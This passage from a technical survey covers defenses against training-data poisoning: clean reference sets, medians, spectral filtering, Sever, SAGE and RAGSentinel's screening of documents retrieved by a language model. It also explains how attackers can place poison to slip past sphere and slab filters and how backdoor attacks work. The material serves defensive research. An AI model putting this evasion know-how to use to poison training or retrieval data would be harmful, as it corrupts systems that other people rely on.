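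The slab filter gets its direction from two averages, so an attacker has to move an average to turn it. This detector gets its directions from the variance, so an attacker can turn them with bursts that stand out from ordinary traffic, without targeting a particular average. In both cases, the defender learns which direction to check from data that the attacker has influenced. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presents a defense as well as further attacks. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a later account of the same problem, reports that replacing principal component analysis with a more robust method made the detector resistant to the poisoning.

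## Obtaining centroids an attacker has not moved

A defender can keep poison out of the centroids by computing them from a clean reference set, a group of examples that the attacker could not tamper with. Without such a set, the defender can replace the plain average with an estimate that a minority of points cannot move far.

### How many clean examples a centroid needs

Even without an attacker, a centroid computed from m clean points misses the true one by chance. If V is the sum of the variances of all the features, the typical miss is

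√(V/m).

For a Gaussian class with d features of standard deviation 1, this is √(d/m). Diakonikolas and Kane note that no other estimate from the same points can improve on that rate.

Error in the estimated centroid barely affects the sphere filter. With 784 features and 100 clean points, the estimate is off by 2.8, but this error is nearly perpendicular to most points' offsets from the true centroid, so the typical distance of a fresh clean point rises only from 28 to 28.14. However, the cut-off will be too low if the defender sets it using the same 100 points. Each of them has pulled the centroid slightly toward itself, so their typical distance is 27.86. Distances vary so little in high dimension that a cut-off at the 95th percentile of these distances would remove about 11% of fresh clean points instead of 5%. The defender can avoid this by setting the cut-off using clean points left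 out of the average.

The slab filter is more sensitive because it depends on a direction. With m clean points in each class, the line between the centroids turns by roughly

tan(turn) = √(2d/m) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖.

The table applies this to the 784-feature version of the earlier example, where the centroids are 4 apart and the sphere's radius is 29. It assumes that the slab still reaches 1.5 on either side of each centroid. The last column gives the lowest first coordinate that a poison point labelled +1 can have, which is 0.5 with the true centroids.

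| Clean points per class | Typical miss of each centroid | Turn of the slab | Lowest first coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 | 45° | −19.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 17° | −8.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 6° | −2.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 1.8° | −0.4 |

With fewer than about 420 clean points per class, chance alone turns the slab farther than 3% poison could. The attacker doesn't choose the direction of this turn, but can exploit it if they know the reference set. To stop poison from crossing the midpoint between the classes, the defender would need about 330,000 clean points per class.

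The example is a hard case because 782 of its features are pure noise. On real data, the turn depends on how large V is compared with the squared gap between the centroids. Wang and colleagues' slab filter worked well on MNIST-1-7 with centroids computed from only 1,000 clean images.

### Scoring new data against trusted data

In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice and colleagues assume that a defender can check only a small part of the data a system collects. They fit an outlier detector to the trusted examples of each class and set the cut-off at a percentile of those examples' scores. The defender then removes any new point that scores above the cut-off for its class.

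Most of their detectors use distances to individual trusted points instead of a centroid. One measures the distance to the fifth-nearest trusted point. Another draws 20 trusted points at random and measures the distance to the nearest. The table shows the test error of a linear classifier with cut-offs at the 99th percentile.

| Data | No poison, no filter | 20% poison, no filter | 20% poison, fifth-nearest point | 20% poison, nearest of 20 |
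|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.4% | 11.6% |
| MNIST-1-7 | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

The attacker in these tests ignored the filter and put the poison far from the clean data. When the attacker instead flipped the labels of randomly chosen Spambase emails, the poison was harder to detect. At 20% poison, the filter that draws 20 trusted points reduced the error only from 18.0% to 14.9%.

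### Why not train on the clean set?

A defender with enough clean data could train the classifier on that data alone. In Paudice and colleagues' experiments, the trusted sets were as large as the training sets, with 200 emails or 800 images in each. A classifier trained on the 800 trusted images should have an error of about 3.7% whatever the attacker does, which is lower than the 7.0% they got by filtering. On Spambase, the two approaches would be about equal.

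The objection is especially strong against the slab filter, because an accurate line between the centroids already provides a classifier. In the 784-feature example, 1,000 clean points per class give a line that is off by 17°. A boundary through the origin at right angles to that line misclassifies 2.8% of fresh points, compared with 2.3% for the best possible boundary, so a defender with that reference set would gain almost nothing from the untrusted data.

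Paudice and colleagues reply that many systems have to retrain as their data change, and that checking all the new data is impractical. A small trusted set can screen a much larger stream. The extra data also help more when a good classifier depends on many features that each appear rarely. IMDB has a vocabulary of 89,527 words, and a thousand checked reviews would not contain most of them. However, a word that never appears in the trusted set has an average count of zero in both classes, so the slab filter puts no limit on poison that uses it.

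### Verifying a few examples of both kinds

*SAGE*, the 2026 image-cleaning method, uses a reference set far too small to train on. In the main tests on CIFAR-10, the set has 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. The poisoned images are meant to show where the attack is, since clean examples show only what normal data look like.

A neural network trained on a separate image collection measures how similar each training image is to the 22 verified ones. The image's score is

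(sum of exp(τ × similarity) over the verified poison) / (sum of exp(τ × similarity) over all verified images),

where a larger τ gives the closest matches more weight. The defender removes images that score 0.5 or more.

The tests used three attacks, each designed to get one chosen test image misclassified. Without a defense, they succeeded in 15% to 100% of runs, depending on the attack and its strength. *SAGE* cut the success rate to at most 5% while removing no more than 2% of the 50,000 training images. The method discarded about 200 clean images when its clean examples were spread evenly across the classes, but about 1,500 to 2,200 when they were drawn from the classes at random. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but this still reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

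These attacks target neural networks and single test images, so the results don't carry over to sphere and slab filters. The method also works only if someone has already found some of the poison and the rest resembles it. An attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, though this would make them somewhat less effective. The paper leaves testing this to future work.

### Reference sets that are compromised or out of date

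Checking examples doesn't guarantee they are clean. *SAGE* cites a 2023 study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had subtle changes and correct labels. The same study found that five defenses that rely on a clean set failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. One did worse than chance when a single image in a set of 100 was poisoned.

A centroid is less fragile than that. In the 784-feature example, one poisoned point within the sphere's radius of 29 can move the average of 100 points by at most 0.29, about a tenth of the error that random sampling already causes. Five such points in the same place could move it by up to 1.45. The defender must still reject extremely distant reference points, since a single one could move the average any distance.

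A reference set can also go out of date. If spammers change their wording, the true spam centroid moves, and a filter that still measures from the old one starts to remove ordinary new spam. The defender can keep adding newly checked messages and dropping old ones, but this takes labour and gives the attacker repeated chances to get poison into the set. If 2.9% of incoming data is poison and inspectors miss 86% of it, a randomly drawn reference set is still about 2.5% poison after inspection. Inspectors would probably catch more of the crude poison used against linear classifiers, such as emails that are just lists of words.

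Researchers still build defenses on clean class centres. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) uses clean data to compute a representative point for each class inside a neural network. It then fine-tunes the network with a penalty on movement toward the attacker's target class.

### Replacing the mean with a median

A defender with no clean data can try a median. Suppose the positive class has five clean points at (1, 0), (3, 0.5), (2, −1), (1.5, 1) and (2.5, −0.5), so its true centroid is (2, 0). An attacker adds three points at (2, 4.8), the position that defeated the filters earlier at ε = 0.3. This moves the mean to (2, 1.8).

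The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each feature separately. In order, the values of the second feature are

−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 4.8, 4.8, 4.8.

The median of the second feature is halfway between the fourth and fifth values, at 0.75, and the median of the first feature is still 2. The poison is 3 from the mean and 4.05 from the median, so a sphere filter with r = 3 keeps it if centred on the mean and removes it if centred on the median. If the attacker moves the poison to (2, 480), the mean moves to (2, 180) and the median stays at (2, 0.75). An attacker who knows that the defender uses the median can still gain a little by placing the poison at (2, 3.75), since a sphere centred on the true centroid would reach only (2, 3).

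With many features, these small errors add up. If 3% of a Gaussian class is poison that is too high in every feature, each feature's median rises by about 0.039 standard deviations. Over d = 784 features, the combined shift is 0.039 × √d, or about 1.09. The plain mean would shift by only 0.84 if the same poison were at distance √d from the centroid. The median is slightly worse than the mean against poison that already passes the sphere, but far better against distant points. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (2021) gives an upper limit on the median's error for more general data. With up to a third of the points corrupted and enough data, the coordinate-wise median is very likely to be within 3σ√d of the true mean, where σ is an upper limit on the spread. In the 784-feature example that limit is 84, which is too large to be useful when the classes are 4 apart.

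The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. Each point pulls on it with the same strength however far away it is, so one distant point has little influence. But the poisoned points can all pull in the same direction. A clean point at distance √d pulls back only weakly, because most of its pull is sideways. If the poison is very far away and makes up a share α of the class, the pulls balance at a shift of about

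α√d / √(1 − 2α).

This shift is 0.87 for 3% poison and 784 features. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) uses the same balancing argument to prove that the shift can grow with √d.

A recent guarantee has the same weakness in a less visible form. *RAGSentinel* (2026) uses a geometric median to screen documents that a language model retrieves. It proves that if k′ of k items are poisoned, and k′ is less than half of k, the geometric median is within

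k/(k − 2k′) × (largest distance between two clean items)

of the clean average. The number of features doesn't appear, but the distance between clean items usually grows with it. In the 784-feature example, two clean points are typically about 40 apart, so with 3% poison the guarantee allows a shift of at least 42.

Coordinate-wise medians also require each feature to be roughly symmetric around its mean, and word counts are far from symmetric. Any word that appears in fewer than half of a class's reviews has a median count of zero, so on IMDB the two class medians would differ only in a few very common words. A slab filter along the line between them would ignore nearly everything that distinguishes positive reviews from negative ones.

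### Removing poison that stretches the data

The spectral filter from *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* avoids the √d problem by using the variance that coordinated poison creates. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, developed a version for everyday use:

1. Compute the mean of the points and find the direction in which they vary most.
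2. If the variance in that direction is no larger than clean data would produce, stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise, remove the points that lie too far out in that direction and start again.

If a share α of the points moves the mean by δ, those points add at least

δ²(1 − α)/α

to the variance in the direction of the shift. In the earlier case with α = 0.03 and δ = 0.84, the extra variance is about 23. If the filter stops only once the excess is below 0.5, any remaining 3% of poison can be shifting the mean by at most 0.12. The formula doesn't contain the number of features.

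| Estimate, with 3% poison in a Gaussian class | Shift with 784 features | Shift with 89,527 features |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, poison at distance √d | 0.84 | 9.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.09 | 11.6 |
| Geometric median | 0.87 | 9.3 |
| Spectral filter, excess variance at most 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Some error always remains. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that an attacker can make two Gaussian classes with slightly different means produce identical poisoned data, so no method can get the error below roughly the poisoned share. If the defender knows only that the variance in every direction is at most σ², the best achievable error is of order σ√ε, where ε here is the poisoned share of the received points. The spectral filter achieves this. (An older estimate, the Tukey median, also avoids the √d problem for Gaussian data, but it is too slow to compute with many features.)

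If the clean data are assumed only to have limited variance, these guarantees require on the order of (d log d)/ε points, where d is the number of features and ε is the fraction of poison. For 784 features and 3% poison, that expression is about 174,000, while MNIST-1-7 has 13,007 points in total. This comparison is rough because the formula leaves out a constant factor, but Enron and IMDB have fewer points than features and are clearly outside the guarantee. The filter must also be given how much clean data vary, and poison can go undetected in a direction where the clean data are already widely spread.

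Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the filter on artificial data with 100 to 400 features, 10% poison and between 100,000 and 400,000 points. Its error nearly matched that of the mean of the clean points alone, while the errors of the plain mean and the geometric median grew with the number of features. A direct implementation often removed nothing, so the researchers adjusted the cut-off until the filter discarded roughly the expected share of poison, a figure a defender would have to guess.

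They also added poison to genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. Plotted along its two main directions of variation, the clean data resembles a map of Europe. A related filter for variances largely recovered the map, but it also removed some real people, mainly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people were from Turkey, so they looked like outliers.

### Filtering by effect on the classifier

A defender can also apply the spectral idea without computing centroids of the inputs. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) trains a classifier on all the data and computes each point's gradient, which describes how that point influences the weights. It then finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes the points whose gradients are most extreme in that direction, retrains and repeats.

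If the clean points' pulls have limited variance in every direction, the guarantee does not get worse with more features. It is still loose for support vector machines, because it bounds the excess test loss at order ε^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, and ε^(1/4) is already 0.42 when ε = 0.03.

The practical results are better. Diakonikolas and colleagues used Koh and colleagues' attacks on the Enron dataset to compare Sever with several other defenses. One of these defenses removed points far from their class mean, which is the sphere filter with empirical centroids. The error without poison was 3%. With 1% poison, Sever's worst error over all the attacks was 7.3%, while the other defenses' worst errors ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%.

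With 3% poison and two rounds of removal, Sever's error stayed at or below 7% on 42 of 48 attacks, but its worst error was 13.5%. In the other six attacks, some of the poison was correctly classified at first, so it did not affect the classifier and Sever could not detect it. Removing the other poisoned points changed the classifier, and the undetected points then began to affect it. A third round of removal brought the error on all six attacks down to at most 7.4%.

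A separate test on drug data shows why distance from the mean was a poor score. With 10% poison, the poisoned points' distances fell in the middle of the clean ones, so no cut-off could have separated the two groups. Sever's scores put the poisoned points clearly at the extreme end.

The Enron comparison has some limits. All the defenses set their removal rates using the true amount of poison. The attacks came from a fixed collection designed to beat older filters, so an attacker who aimed at Sever directly might do more damage. The comparison included neither the slab filter nor a sphere filter with a robust centroid.

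### What better centroids can restore

Searches of research from 2025 and 2026 found no test of a robust mean as the centroid in a sphere or slab filter. Gulciftci and Gursoy's 2025 distance rule still uses the plain mean. The closest test is in *SAGE*, which includes an older defense called SPECTRE. SPECTRE estimates a robust mean and covariance for each class inside a neural network, then looks for points that stand out after scaling away the usual variation. The attacks were backdoors, which make a network give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a hidden pattern. SPECTRE cut the success rate of one attack from 91% to 12%, but three others still succeeded 56% to 90% of the time.

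Recovering the true centroids exactly would be a large gain on the image datasets when there is a lot of poison, but even that would not be enough on IMDB, where the filters failed with the true centroids.
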